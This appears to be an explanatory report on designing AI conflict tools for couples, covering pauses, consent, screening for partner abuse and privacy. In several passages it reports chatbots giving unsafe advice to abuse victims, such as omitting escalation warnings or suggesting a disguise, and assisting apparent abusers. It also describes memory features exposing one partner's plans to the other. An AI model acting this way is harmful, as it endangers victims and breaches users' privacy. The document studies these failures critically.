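An anonymous reviewer raised two further objections in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2024). The first was that nothing had provoked the couples before the game, so there was little reason to expect aggression. The second was that the study couldn't show why waiting helped, because it didn't establish whether the players were cooling down, distracting themselves or brooding. In reply, McCurry and colleagues added the second experiment, in which players also described their thoughts. One player wrote that the breaks reminded them that they loved their partner and had nothing to prove.

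The reviewer did accept the main finding and noted that it agreed with earlier work by Finkel, DeWall and colleagues (2009), who proposed that time to think is one of four factors that determine whether a violent impulse towards a partner becomes a violent act.

The publicity for the experiment overstated the evidence. The University of St Andrews announced in *Cheaper than couples counselling* (2024) that a five-second break during an argument could stop it from escalating. But the couples were playing a game, not arguing. They looked happy most of the time, and their blasts did not escalate as the game went on.

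Players in McCurry and colleagues' study could not skip the wait, whereas SpeakSoftly's users can dismiss the pop-up as soon as it appears. This difference matters for conflict tools because a pop-up that users can dismiss immediately doesn't guarantee a pause. A designer could combine the two approaches by disabling the skip button for the first five seconds. Some evidence supports this change, which would be simple to make and easy to test against the current version.

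### Twenty minutes apart

Longer time-outs are meant to give a racing heart time to slow down, which takes more than the few seconds that may be enough to stop an impulse. According to The Gottman Institute's *Marriage and Couples*, researchers in John Gottman's laboratory asked couples to stop arguing and read magazines for 20 minutes while their heart rates returned to normal. The break "dramatically changed the discussion" that followed, and the couples regained their sense of humour.

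The study used what *Proximal Change Experiments With Couples* (Gottman, Ryan and colleagues, 2005) calls a proximal change experiment. A couple discusses a disagreement twice, with a short intervention in between, and the researchers look for changes in the second discussion. The method is good at detecting immediate effects, but it can't show whether the couple argues any better a month later.

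The word "dramatically" comes from the institute, which is not a neutral source because it promotes the Gottmans' methods. The heart-rate explanation implies that a break should last until both partners have calmed down. Some people will need much longer than others, so the explanation doesn't support 20 minutes as a threshold.

Other experiments of this kind suggest that what people do during a break matters. *A Proximal Change Experiment Testing Two Communication Exercises* (2011) studied 100 couples with an abusive male partner. Each couple discussed a conflict twice, and between the discussions each man received one of two short lessons or a time-out. One lesson taught him to replace a negative reply with a neutral one, and the other taught him to accept the reasonable part of a complaint. Men who had either lesson showed a greater drop in aggressive feelings than men who had the time-out.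 The partners of the men who had a lesson also reported feeling less aggressive, though they had no lesson themselves.

In the time-out described in *Differential Treatment Response of Proactive and Reactive Partner Abusive Men* (Babcock, Kini and colleagues, 2024), the man listened to music for eight minutes, with instructions to relax and not to think about the argument. The lessons also took eight minutes, so every couple had a break. The experiment therefore shows that a lesson can improve a break, but it did not test whether a break is better than continuing the argument.

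Babcock and colleagues also reanalysed the results for 81 of the couples to see which lesson suited which men. They expected impulsively violent men to gain most from learning to give neutral replies, and deliberately violent men to gain most from learning to accept a complaint, but they found roughly the reverse. Specialists who had interviewed both partners about past violence still wrongly predicted which advice would help, which is a reason for caution about software that has access to only the last 20 messages.

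In *The Effects of Briefly Interrupting Marital Conflict*, Gottman and Tabares (2018) interrupted 94 couples' discussions with an exercise in paying compliments, an exercise in criticising, or a control condition. On average, the change in emotional tone from the first discussion to the second did not differ between the three groups. How the tone changed depended largely on what the couples actually did during the exercise.

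Couples can also waste a break. The Gottman Institute warns that people may spend the time apart in "self-righteous indignation", going over what their partner did wrong. Owen could leave for 20 minutes, reread Ruth's messages and return with a longer list of complaints. If a conflict tool offers a break, it should probably suggest an activity unrelated to the argument. It should wait until the break is over to offer an analysis of the chat, because an earlier analysis would keep Owen's mind on the quarrel.

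### The partner who waits

A break that calms one person can alarm the other. For *Supporting Hard Conversations in Close Relationships Through Design*, Baughan, Tian and colleagues (2024) interviewed six therapists and 21 people who had recently argued online, mostly with friends or romantic partners. The people who had argued valued being able to walk away from a text conversation and calm down. But they often became anxious when the other person went silent without explanation, and some relationships ended over it.

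To the other partner, an unexplained break looks the same as stonewalling, which means refusing to respond or take part in the conversation. If Owen stops answering his partner Ruth in the middle of an argument, she can't tell whether he is calming down or sulking. She can tell a break from stonewalling if he says that he is stopping, says when he will be back, and then comes back.

Programmes for men who have been violent to their partners teach time-outs with set rules. *Time Out* (Wistow, Kelly and Westmarland, 2017) analyses interviews with 44 men in British programmes and 27 women who were their current or former partners. Most programmes suggest a time-out of about an hour. The man explains the method to his partner beforehand, at a calm moment, and tells her when he is leaving. He must not drive, drink or take drugs while he is away. One man said he texts after an hour to ask whether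 he may come back, and takes another hour if he is still angry. One woman said her partner kept a flask of tea ready so that he could leave at any time.

The rules also list ways to misuse a time-out, such as storming out and calling it a time-out afterwards, using one as an excuse to go to the pub, or ordering the other person to take one. Wistow and colleagues found that some men used time-outs to control their partners. Even a correct time-out can frighten someone who has learned to see it as a sign that violence is possible. McCurry and colleagues expect breaks to have no effect on planned, systematic abuse. The rules about notice and return still make sense for ordinary couples, but a program shouldn't treat taking breaks as evidence that a relationship is safe.

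Software could handle the announcement easily. Ruth could press a pause button, and Owen would see that she had stopped and would return at half past eight. Handling Owen's messages during the pause is harder. It would be better to let him write but hide his messages from Ruth until she comes back, because blocking them would let her silence him whenever he made a good point, and delivering them all immediately would let him send 20 while she was trying to calm down. He would need another way to reach her about something urgent, such as collecting a child from school.

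A pause of a few seconds, by contrast, is best left unannounced. Most people won't notice a five-second delay in a text conversation. If SpeakSoftly notified Ruth each time it held one of Owen's messages, she would learn that he had written something hostile even if he deleted it before it was sent.

### Skipped prompts and unread advice

Design friction is a deliberate obstacle that makes an action slower or harder. Most messaging software aims for as little friction as possible. Chan and colleagues argue that this is part of the problem when couples fight, because an angry message reaches the partner before the sender has had time to reconsider. More than half of their participants said that a pop-up interruption gave them space to calm down. One said it stopped the impulse to send a very aggressive message.

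Friction does little for a user who skips every prompt. Suppose Owen finds the skip button in the first week and starts pressing it without reading the prompts. Ruth then receives every insult he writes, with a delay of about a second. Chan and colleagues don't report how often people skipped, so their averages could combine participants who revised most of their messages with others who revised none. Two participants complained that the suggestions became repetitive within a single conversation, which gives people a good reason to stop reading them.

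If Owen repeatedly skips the prompt, the program should interrupt him less often, only for the clearest attacks, and ask him at a calm moment whether he still wants the prompts. Making the prompt harder to dismiss, beyond a delay of a few seconds, would be a mistake because the program will sometimes be wrong about a message and Owen can always switch to an app without prompts.

The advice can also be too long for an angry person to read. In the interviews, 70% of participants chose the Empathetic Guide as the most effective version, 21% chose the Neutral Guide and 9% the Basic Reminder. But several of them said the Empathetic Guide's longer text was easy to ignore in an intense real conflict. One found it more persuasive but preferred the Neutral Guide, which they could read at a glance, because they had no patience for long texts when emotions were running high.

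Chan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the emotional language, which they think takes more effort to process, and say that the Empathetic Guide's suggestions were not substantially longer. But their participants complained specifically about length. Even the Neutral Guide isn't very short, since its instructions require it to analyse the sender's emotions and needs, point out the problem in the message, summarise the four parts of Nonviolent Communication and offer an example sentence. Someone in a rage needs only the example sentence. The program could show that first and put the rest behind a button, or save it for after the argument.

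The Empathetic Guide gives points only for revised messages, so somebody who is polite from the start gets nothing, and the quickest way to collect points is to write an insult and then correct it. One participant said the thumbs-up made them competitive and eager to collect more, though they took this as encouragement to behave well. Rewarding a whole conversation without attacks would avoid this problem.

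SpeakSoftly also has some harmful friction, because couples must leave their usual messaging app and log in to a separate web page before the program can help them. Three participants said that people in a heated argument are unlikely to do that, so the couples who most need a pause may never reach the program. Chan and colleagues suggest building the feature into existing messaging apps. That would remove the obstacle, but it would also make the program part of every conversation the couple has, including the many that are not arguments.

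## Voluntary use, consent and abusive relationships

Building a conflict tool into a couple's usual messaging app would also make the tool harder to avoid, and SpeakSoftly's risk plan relies on people being able to avoid it. Use is voluntary when each partner can refuse the tool, stop using it or take a conversation elsewhere without penalty. Chan and colleagues made use voluntary during the four weeks of real conflicts to protect participants' privacy and emotional well-being.

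The words "without penalty" matter because people who are able to stop using a tool may still be punished for stopping. If Owen closes the program and Ruth then refuses to speak to him until he logs in again, his use isn't voluntary. Researchers can also impose a penalty, for example by withholding payment from people who stop. Chan and colleagues paid their participants and analysed real-life data only from those who had used all three versions of the program. They don't say whether payment depended on using all three.

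Voluntary use protects people from the tool if three things are true:

- They can tell which conversations are too sensitive for it.
- They are free to act on that judgement.
- Leaving the tool is at least as safe as using it.

Chan and colleagues don't defend these assumptions, but all three are reasonable for many couples. Ruth may know that Owen can joke about his mother's drinking but can't bear a question about it, which no program could learn from 20 messages. Many participants also seem to have used their freedom to go elsewhere, which is how Chan and colleagues explain why only 14 people completed the real-life phase. But some people may have stayed away only because logging in to a separate website was a nuisance, in which case the low number would not be evidence of their judgement.

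### Judging a conversation while angry

The risk plan relies on angry users to notice when a conversation has become too sensitive and to move it elsewhere, but SpeakSoftly exists because angry people forget what they know about talking calmly.

Both ideas can be right if people make the decision before an argument starts. On a quiet Sunday, Ruth can decide never to discuss Owen's ex in the app. At midnight, in an argument that began with the washing-up, she is much less likely to think about where to have that conversation. If she had put the ex on a private list of off-limits subjects, the app could remind her of her decision.

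Even a calm person can misjudge the risk, because it is easier to recognise that a subject is private than that a relationship is dangerous. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) collected 475 posts from a large Reddit forum for relationship advice, each with a clearly identifiable victim and perpetrator, for *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*. They treat the posts as reflecting an early stage of awareness, because the writers describe unhealthy or abusive behaviour that they may not yet recognise as abuse. Somebody at that stage has no reason to think a conflict tool is unsuitable for them.

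### Where people go when they leave

When a couple leaves SpeakSoftly, the argument continues by phone, in another app or in person, without prompts and without a researcher who expects a report afterwards.

A couple who leaves the program is no worse off than before the study, but they lose whatever help it gives. The risk plan describes SpeakSoftly's reminders to pause as a safeguard in their own right, yet it encourages couples to take their most sensitive arguments elsewhere, where they won't get those reminders. Leaving is therefore a real loss unless the reminders do little, in which case they aren't much of a safeguard.

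Voluntary use therefore limits the harm that the tool can do, but doesn't reduce the harm of the argument itself. This limit is still worthwhile because designers are responsible for their own product first. They could also easily make it safer to leave the chat. When someone closes it during a quarrel, the program could suggest a break with an agreed time to resume, and give the number of a human service for anyone who feels unsafe.

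### Agreement from both partners

If either partner leaves SpeakSoftly, the other can't continue, because a conversation needs two people. Joining should require a separate decision from each partner, but one partner's enthusiasm can easily lead the other to consent. Owen may sign up because Ruth told him he would if he cared about the relationship. That is ordinary pressure, and he can probably still say no. Someone who is afraid of their partner may be unable to say no, and their consent form will look the same as Owen's.

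Asking people separately makes it easier to refuse. Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation*, invited separating parents to take part in research by approaching each one in a private room. In 14 of 108 cases, only one parent agreed and provided data, and in another 13, one or both refused. Parents who are already separating have less to lose by disagreeing than couples who live together, so the same method might produce fewer refusals in a study like SpeakSoftly's. Chan and colleagues obtained informed consent from every participant, but they don't say whether they asked partners separately.

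General chatbots raise a harder problem because nobody asks the absent partner for consent. Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI* describes how Claire looked through her boyfriend's ChatGPT account and found the question "How do I explain the breakup?" He had written many threads about her and uploaded screenshots of their messages. When she confronted him, he accused her of violating his privacy. He had a point, but he had also shared her messages with a company without asking her.

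Requiring both partners to consent would have protected Claire, but it would be a bad rule for chatbots in general, because a woman whose husband frightens her would need his permission before asking a chatbot for advice about him. People have always described their partners to friends and counsellors without permission, and some need to do it in secret.

Whose consent a tool needs should depend on what it does. A program that hosts or intervenes in a couple's conversation should get separate consent from each partner. A person who asks a chatbot for advice shouldn't need anyone's consent, though the designer can reduce the absent partner's loss of privacy, for example by suggesting that the user describe the quarrel instead of uploading it. A rehearsal tool such as ConflictLens falls in between. Its designers recommend consent from both partners, which suits a couple who want to practise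 together but would exclude someone preparing for a conversation that frightens them.

### Abuse with and without insults

Intimate partner violence (IPV) is physical, sexual or psychological abuse by a current or former partner. Coercive control is a pattern of domination through monitoring, isolation, threats or rules. It can accompany physical violence but can also work without it, because a person who has learned what happens when they disobey may comply without further punishment.

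Estimates of intimate partner violence depend on whether researchers count only physical acts or also include psychological abuse and control. In the divorce mediation studies that Ballard and colleagues reviewed, 50% to 60% of cases commonly involved reported violence. When one study also counted emotional abuse and coercive control, 85% of wives and 77% of husbands reported abuse. These couples were separating, so the rates for couples in general are lower.

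Coercive control is difficult to recognise because its parts can look harmless on their own. Partners who share their phone locations because both find it convenient aren't controlling each other, and one jealous message isn't a pattern. A woman interviewed for SpeakSoftly complained that her partner kept correcting her for staying up late and eating spicy food, and felt he ignored her need for autonomy. That sounds irritating, but she kept eating what she liked, and nothing in her account suggests she was afraid to.

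The most useful test for abuse is how one partner reacts when the other says no. Sulking is an ordinary problem, but better communication won't help if the partner makes threats, confiscates a bank card or spends a week monitoring the other. Voluntary use as a safeguard depends on both partners being able to refuse safely, so it is weakest for the people who need it most.

### Why mediation can endanger a victim

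Family mediators have argued for decades about whether to accept couples with a history of abuse. In joint mediation, both partners negotiate in one room with a mediator's help. The process depends on each being able to say what they want. A victim may agree to whatever the abuser proposes because she is afraid of what will happen at home. If she speaks openly, he may punish her afterwards. The agreement can also create new danger, for example by having the parents hand over the children at one parent's home.

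Ballard and colleagues cite several studies in which agreements from violent and non-violent cases differed little on matters such as custody and supervised visits. This is worrying because one would expect a history of violence to change the arrangements.

Defenders of mediation reply that excluding every victim assumes none of them can look after their own interests. Mediation is usually cheaper than going to court, and it lets parents make their own decisions. Supporters also say it reduces conflict, but the evidence comes from studies that left out cases with a history of violence. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021) took a middle position. They ran a trial with parents who reported high levels of intimate partner violence, comparing an ordinary return to court with two forms of mediation designed to protect the parties.

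A conflict tool can produce promises, apologies and disclosures, all of which an abusive partner can use, even though it doesn't draw up custody agreements. It also has less control than a mediator over what happens after a session. For example, both partners may be in the same flat when a SpeakSoftly session ends.

### How mediators look for abuse

How a mediator asks about violence strongly affects whether people report it. Ballard and colleagues describe a study of couples seeking marital therapy, in which only 6% of wives mentioned violence when listing their major marital problems. In separate interviews, 44% said yes to a direct question about physical abuse. On a questionnaire that listed specific acts, 53% of the same wives reported violence. Many people evidently don't volunteer that they have experienced violence, and some don't apply the word to being pushed or slapped.

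Ballard and colleagues then tested whether mediators could do without such a questionnaire. An IPV researcher and a women's shelter advocate had trained the mediators, most of whom were law students. The mediators checked court records, asked about past conflict and almost always talked to each parent alone. In a randomly chosen half of the 61 cases, parents also completed a 24-item questionnaire about specific behaviour, including whether the other parent "demanded I obey" or "controlled my coming and going". The mediators didn't see the answers.

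Parents reported violence on the questionnaire in 20 cases, and the mediators missed it in 11. Mediators were more likely to notice violence when a mother reported many different kinds of violent act, but a score for its severity and frequency did not predict whether they noticed it. A mediator could therefore miss a case where the same serious act of violence happened every week.

The Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC) is a structured interview meant to prevent this. Its 37 questions about behaviour cover physical and sexual violence, threats, stalking, psychological abuse and coercive control, both in the past year and over the whole relationship. Other questions cover injuries, weapons and fear. The instructions for *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns Version 4 (MASIC-4)* (2020) recommend looking at court or police records first, where possible.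 Pokman, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)*, studied the interview's reliability and validity with clients of three family mediation clinics.

*Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) compared MASIC with a set of more general questions, such as "Has there been violence in your relationship?" The researchers randomly assigned 741 people at a court programme in Washington, DC, to one or the other, and staff interviewed each party separately. People screened with MASIC were more likely to report violence, injury and fear.

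The better questions had less effect on what the staff did. Neither set of questions made staff more likely overall to advise against joint mediation. However, when staff used MASIC, they identified more high-risk cases, and a larger percentage of those cases stayed out of joint mediation. Rossi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 965 divorcing couples in which about 60% reported some physical violence, but mediators turned away only 7% of those couples, or around 40 out of 580.

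Some of the other 540 may have been good candidates for mediation, perhaps because the violence was minor or long past. The figure still shows that detecting abuse doesn't help unless somebody has decided beforehand how to respond. Many mediators start without screening for abuse. *New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (Feinstein, 2023) cites a survey in which only 11% of family mediators had screened for IPV, or had seen screening results, before mediation began.

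Studies can't measure what share of all abuse screening catches, because they always compare its results with what people report on another questionnaire, and some victims will deny abuse on every form. Mediators who rely on their own impressions miss about half of the abuse that a specific questionnaire reveals. This is a strong reason to use one, even though the trial that found this was small and most of its mediators were students.

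Software could copy most of this method. It can question each partner through a separate login, and people may find it easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger. But an app can't verify who else is in the room, as an interviewer in an office can. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier warnings that a perpetrator may have access to the victim's phone. A screening form should therefore leave no trace on the screen or in the browser, and a rejection shouldn't reveal its reason. If an app told Marcus that it couldn't accept him and Lena because of her answers, it would put her in danger.

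### Who could join the Amanda and SpeakSoftly studies

Amanda is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and acts as a relationship therapist for one partner. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a writing exercise and reports similar effects on most outcomes. Vowels and colleagues screened volunteers for risk before the trial, which Chan and colleagues don't report doing.

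| | Amanda trial | SpeakSoftly study |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | One partner, alone | Both partners |
| Relationships sought | Any with a specific problem to discuss | Frequent text conflicts involving verbal aggression |
| Reported screening for abuse | Physical harm, threats of harm, frequent emotional abuse | None |
| Reported screening for suicidal thoughts | Yes | None |
| Reported help for people turned away because of risk | Links to support services | None |

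Of the 615 people who completed Amanda's eligibility survey, 191 (31%) were ineligible. This figure combines people at risk with people who had no specific relationship problem to discuss, so it isn't an estimate of how common abuse is. Vowels and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, which would have helped anyone planning a similar tool see how many potential users it would have to turn away.

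Amanda's designers defined frequent emotional abuse by examples such as being regularly insulted, screamed at or cursed at. SpeakSoftly's designers advertised for couples whose text conflicts frequently involved verbal aggression. Some of the people SpeakSoftly's designers sought would therefore have been ineligible for the Amanda study.

Chan and colleagues had good reason to recruit couples who insult each other, because they were testing a program that catches insults. They could still have excluded anyone who was afraid of their partner by asking a few private questions about fear, threats and physical harm. They may have asked such questions and not reported it. The only requirements they report are that participants were adults and used a large enough screen.

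Amanda's screening also has gaps. The published rules don't mention monitoring, isolation or control of money, so a woman whose husband reads her messages but never raises his voice could have qualified. The rules also cover only harm that people suffer from their partner, so someone who hits their partner could truthfully report no abuse, join the trial and discuss the relationship with a sympathetic chatbot. MASIC also covers only the other person's behaviour, to avoid making people incriminate themselves. But mediators interview both parties and may learn of the abuse from the victim, whereas a tool that serves one partner has no access to the other's account.

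Screening at the start matters more if the chatbot can't be relied on to detect danger later. When Vowels and colleagues reviewed conversations with the chatbot Amanda, they found three with a possible safety concern, and Amanda had explored only one of the concerns. None of the three is described as involving abuse, so the trial offers no evidence about how Amanda responds to abuse.

### A polite message from a controlling partner

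Suppose Marcus and Lena use SpeakSoftly. Marcus monitors where Lena goes, and the last time she objected, he took away her bank card for three days. One evening he writes, "Your location was off last night and I felt worried. I need to know you're safe. Could you leave it on from now on?"

The message contains no insult, label or accusation, and it follows the four parts of Nonviolent Communication. Under SpeakSoftly's published rules, the program should deliver it immediately.

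Lena answers, "Stop tracking me. You're a control freak." This contains a command and a label, so the program should hold the message and suggest something gentler. Lena gets a warning about verbal aggression, but Marcus, who is controlling her, does not. If she clicks the robot icon for help, the program will analyse the chat to help her understand Marcus's feelings, and may well describe him as anxious and in need of reassurance.

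Chan and colleagues report no test of such a case, so this is a prediction from the program's rules, and the model might sometimes do better. Even a more capable model would still have this problem, because a kind man whose girlfriend was in a car accident last month could just as easily have sent Marcus's message. The two cases differ in what happens when she refuses, which the last 20 messages don't include.

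The right test comes from Nonviolent Communication, which counts something as a request only if the other person can refuse it without punishment. Only Lena knows whether she can refuse Marcus in this way, so before explaining his needs to her, the program could ask her privately what usually happens when she says no. If her answer suggested fear, the program should stop coaching her to empathise and offer her a specialist service, without giving Marcus any sign of this.

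The tool shouldn't push her to stand up to him either. Lena may have good reasons to send a soft reply tonight, and she can judge Marcus's temper better than any software. But it would be a mistake to count that reply as a success. By SpeakSoftly's measures, a conversation in which Lena apologises and turns her location back on would look excellent, because it contains no verbal aggression and plenty of empathy.

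### How models respond to abuse

Models usually respond well when somebody describes violence plainly. Marcantonio and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence, and concluded that general models such as ChatGPT consistently answered questions on the subject accurately. A test in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) included a woman who sometimes has bruises after fights with her husband and whose husband says she is overreacting. Gemini answered that the bruises were serious, that she should put her safety first and that her husband's dismissiveness was also concerning.

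Mendelson (2026), in *Can Chatbots Help Prevent Intimate Partner Violence?*, summarises the same review and notes that models were far weaker at recognising subtle abusive dynamics, or abuse that people described indirectly, than at recognising more obvious abuse. This is a serious limitation for conflict tools, because people who open one usually think they have a communication problem.

An experiment by Prama and colleagues shows how much models disagree about such cases. They wrote four versions of each of their 475 Reddit posts, changing only the partners' sexes, and asked four models whether each version described IPV. The table gives the results for the versions with a female victim and a male perpetrator. The last category covers abuse through technology and coercive control.

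| Model | Posts labelled as IPV | Posts labelled as technological abuse or coercive control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT model | 16% | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 31% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32% | 17% |

The models assessed the same stories, so some of them must be badly wrong. Prama and colleagues had no expert judgements to compare them with, so nobody knows which. A model that finds abuse in a third of the posts may be correctly detecting abuse or may be raising false alarms. Either way, whether a user hears that their relationship might be abusive depends partly on which company's chatbot they use.

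All four models were also less likely to identify IPV when the perpetrator was a woman, though the size of the effect varied. The OpenAI model labelled 16% of the stories as IPV when a man was abusing a woman, and 12% when a woman was abusing a man. For Gemini and Llama, that difference was less than one percentage point. A designer using a model to screen couples would need to check for this bias, or the program might miss more abused men.

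A chatbot that recognises abuse may still give unsafe advice. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, asked four chatbots questions that abuse victims had about technology, such as how to tell whether an ex has installed spyware. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two specialised services for survivors of intimate partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers rated 268 answers and found a flaw in accuracy, completeness or safety in 86% of them. Critical safety warnings were missing from 60% of the answers.

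The omission most relevant to conflict tools was the risk of escalation, which is that an abuser who notices a change may become more dangerous. The researchers noted 80 instances where an answer should have mentioned this risk and didn't. All four chatbots also advised people who evidently lived with their abuser to secure the home Wi-Fi. The abuser would probably know the new password and might retaliate.

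The failure rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots, because an answer could fail for leaving out one warning and both general models are now far behind the best available ones. But the researchers gave the models an advantage that conflict tools usually lack. Their prompt for GPT-4o stated that the user was a victim of abuse and that her safety came first. The specialised services did no better than the general models, and they also answered about two-thirds of a separate set of questions that seemed to come from abusers.

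More recent tests still find dangerous mistakes. *HelpBench* (2026) measures the quality of advice on privacy, safety and security. It scored 14% of answers below 65%, and the most critical failures came in situations such as domestic violence involving technology. One model advised a person hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

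### Advice about leaving an abusive partner

Leaving an abusive partner can be the most dangerous point in the relationship. Mendelson explains that trying to leave sometimes increases the risk of violence, and that an abuser's control over money, housing or transport can make leaving nearly impossible.

Ungless and Sastry (2026), in *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, studied what chatbots tell people about break-ups. They reviewed media reports and early research, then examined English-language chatbot conversations from two existing datasets. They found that the advice put people at risk of harm, especially people trying to end a relationship that involved intimate partner violence (IPV). Their analysis was exploratory and used real conversations to illustrate the risks, so it doesn't establish how often chatbots give such advice or how many people following it has harmed.

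A chatbot can give dangerous advice when the user's question does not mention abuse. In an interview for *What Turning To AI Bots For Relationship Advice Is Really Doing* (Wallace, 2025), Ungless gave the example of someone who has decided to leave a boyfriend and asks the chatbot how to do it. A considerate general answer would be to meet him in person, somewhere private, and explain the reasons honestly. For a woman with a violent boyfriend, that could be the worst possible plan. Ungless warned that chatbots give generic advice that seems personal only because it includes details the user has provided.

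A chatbot could reduce this risk by asking, before it suggests a plan, whether the user is worried about how their partner will react. Most people would say no and lose only a few seconds. Anyone who said yes would need advice on when it is safe to leave, where to go and who could help, instead of the plan. Ungless and Sastry recommend that companies work with IPV experts on such advice, which makes sense because the question is only useful if the chatbot handles the answer well.

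Refusing to discuss abusive relationships would fail people who have nobody else to ask. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 31,222 real chatbot conversations in which users showed signs of moderate or severe vulnerability. In about a quarter of them, the user's friends, family or other support were absent, estranged or unwanted. Risks of abuse or violence appeared in a smaller but meaningful share. Isolation is a method of coercive control, so a controlling partner may have left someone with only a chatbot to confide in. A tool made for couples can reasonably turn such a person away from joint sessions if it privately directs them to people who can help. A general chatbot does not screen users for eligibility, so it has to be able to give safe advice to anyone who asks.

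## Sensitive disclosures and who can see them

People who confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell have a strong interest in keeping the conversation private. Conflict tools routinely collect such confidences because they ask people what they feel and why. People may also tell these tools more than they would tell a human listener. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite evidence that people disclose more when they believe their interviewer is a machine, and other evidence that this belief makes no difference.

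### What counts as a leak

A disclosure leaks when it reaches someone it was not meant for, but people rarely say who they mean it for. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, offers a way to decide whether one has leaked. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as holding that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its social setting. Those norms depend on who passes the information on, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people shared it.

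If Owen tells his doctor that he is drinking again, the doctor can tell a specialist who is treating him. But the doctor would breach his confidence by telling his partner, Ruth, even though she is closer to Owen than the specialist is and may have guessed already.

The theory also covers a case that a rule based on the user's wishes would miss. When Owen pastes Ruth's messages into a chatbot, he intends the company that runs it to receive them. But Ruth wrote them to Owen in a private argument, which gave her no reason to expect that a company would get a copy.

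Contextual integrity is harder to apply to couples than to hospitals, which have written rules about who may see a record. Some couples read each other's phones freely, and others would consider that a betrayal. Many couples discover their rule only when one partner breaks it. A conflict tool therefore can't look up the right norm and often has to ask the partners.

### Four routes

Information can leak from a conflict tool in four ways:

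- The provider receives whatever the user types, because the model usually runs on its computers.
- The other partner can learn a secret from the tool itself, through something it writes or displays in a shared conversation.
- Outsiders can obtain a stored conversation. They include courts, hackers and anyone who picks up an unlocked phone.
- One partner can upload the other's words, so a company may hold the messages of someone who has never used its product.

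A measure that prevents one kind of exposure often does nothing about the others. Encryption on a company's servers may stop a hacker, but it won't help if Ruth leaves her laptop open on the kitchen table. Uploads also increase the risk of other kinds of exposure, because once Owen has pasted in Ruth's messages, the company has them and a court can ask for them.

How a provider may use the text depends on the account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats from personal accounts, and what ChatGPT remembers from them, to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can turn it off. OpenAI does not train on business accounts by default. A company may also have staff review some conversations for safety.

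### SpeakSoftly's data path

Chan and colleagues describe how SpeakSoftly handles data in more detail than is available for most products. The researchers' server sends messages to Google's Gemini model with instructions that include both partners' usernames. When Ruth asks for an analysis of the chat, the instructions also include Owen's gender. The server, which belongs to a university laboratory, keeps the chat history in a database.

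| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames that participants choose themselves | Google or a hacker easily putting a name to a chat | People may choose their real names, and the story may identify them anyway |
| Chat history on a laboratory server | A company building up a full record | The researchers, a hacker or a court could still obtain the record |
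| Single-turn requests, in which the model keeps nothing for the next one | Gemini accumulating a history of the relationship | Every message still goes to Google, and a request for analysis includes up to 20 |
| Terms that exclude retention and training | Google later leaking the text or handing it to a court | The protection depends on the terms and on Google following them |
| Suggestions that only the user can see | The other partner reading private advice | Someone can look at the screen |

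These measures are sensible, but they do more to limit what Google holds than to protect the laboratory's own copy. In describing the data path, Chan and colleagues give no date for deleting the chats, and they mention a username at login but no password. If there was no password, either partner could have logged in as the other, since they would know each other's usernames.

The usernames are supposed to disguise participants, but the program also uses them to address people personally. These purposes conflict because someone who wants friendly advice during a quarrel may prefer to be called by their real name than "User 47".

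SpeakSoftly does well at keeping one partner's secrets from the other because it analyzes a chat that both have already read. Both partners also agreed to take part, so neither uploads the other's words without their knowledge.

The exception is the held messages. If Owen writes something vicious and then softens it, Ruth never sees the original, but Google has processed it. The researchers evidently had access to some originals too, because their paper shows paraphrases of two beside the senders' revised versions. Held messages include the worst things each partner nearly said, so a leak of them could do more harm than a leak of an ordinary chat history. The program could delete each original as soon as its sender has decided what to send.

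### Stories that identify people

People who know a couple can recognise them from what happened, even when a pseudonym hides their names. Chan and colleagues' paper identifies one woman only as E, but it describes how her partner made excuses for forgetting their anniversary. He told her that he did not often check the calendar, and she asked whether the anniversary existed only because of a calendar.

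A stranger could not identify E from this, but her partner would recognise the exchange immediately, despite the pseudonym. If he read on, he would learn why she keeps threatening to break up with him.

Chan and colleagues paraphrased the chat messages they published, which stops anyone from finding them by searching for the exact words. However, paraphrasing doesn't change the events described. To disguise a couple from people who know them, researchers would have to change the facts, for example by turning a forgotten anniversary into a missed concert, and tell readers they had done so. They could also show each participant the passages about them before publication.

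### One account, two conversations

Many couples share a laptop. Ruth has decided to leave Owen in March and doesn't want to tell him until she has found a flat. On Monday, she tells ChatGPT about the plan and asks how to get out of a joint tenancy. On Saturday, she and Owen open a new chat on her account and ask whether they should renew their lease for another year.

If memory is on, ChatGPT can use relevant details from past chats and saved memories. Some plans also let it use files and connected apps such as Gmail. A plan to move out is relevant to a lease, so ChatGPT might reply, "Since you're planning to move out in March, ask for a shorter term." Owen would learn from this reply that his relationship was ending, even though the memory feature was working as designed.

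Owen could also learn of Ruth's plan from a reply that doesn't mention it. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources it used to personalise an answer, including past chats, and Owen could open one. An email from a letting agent could reveal the plan even if Ruth had never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

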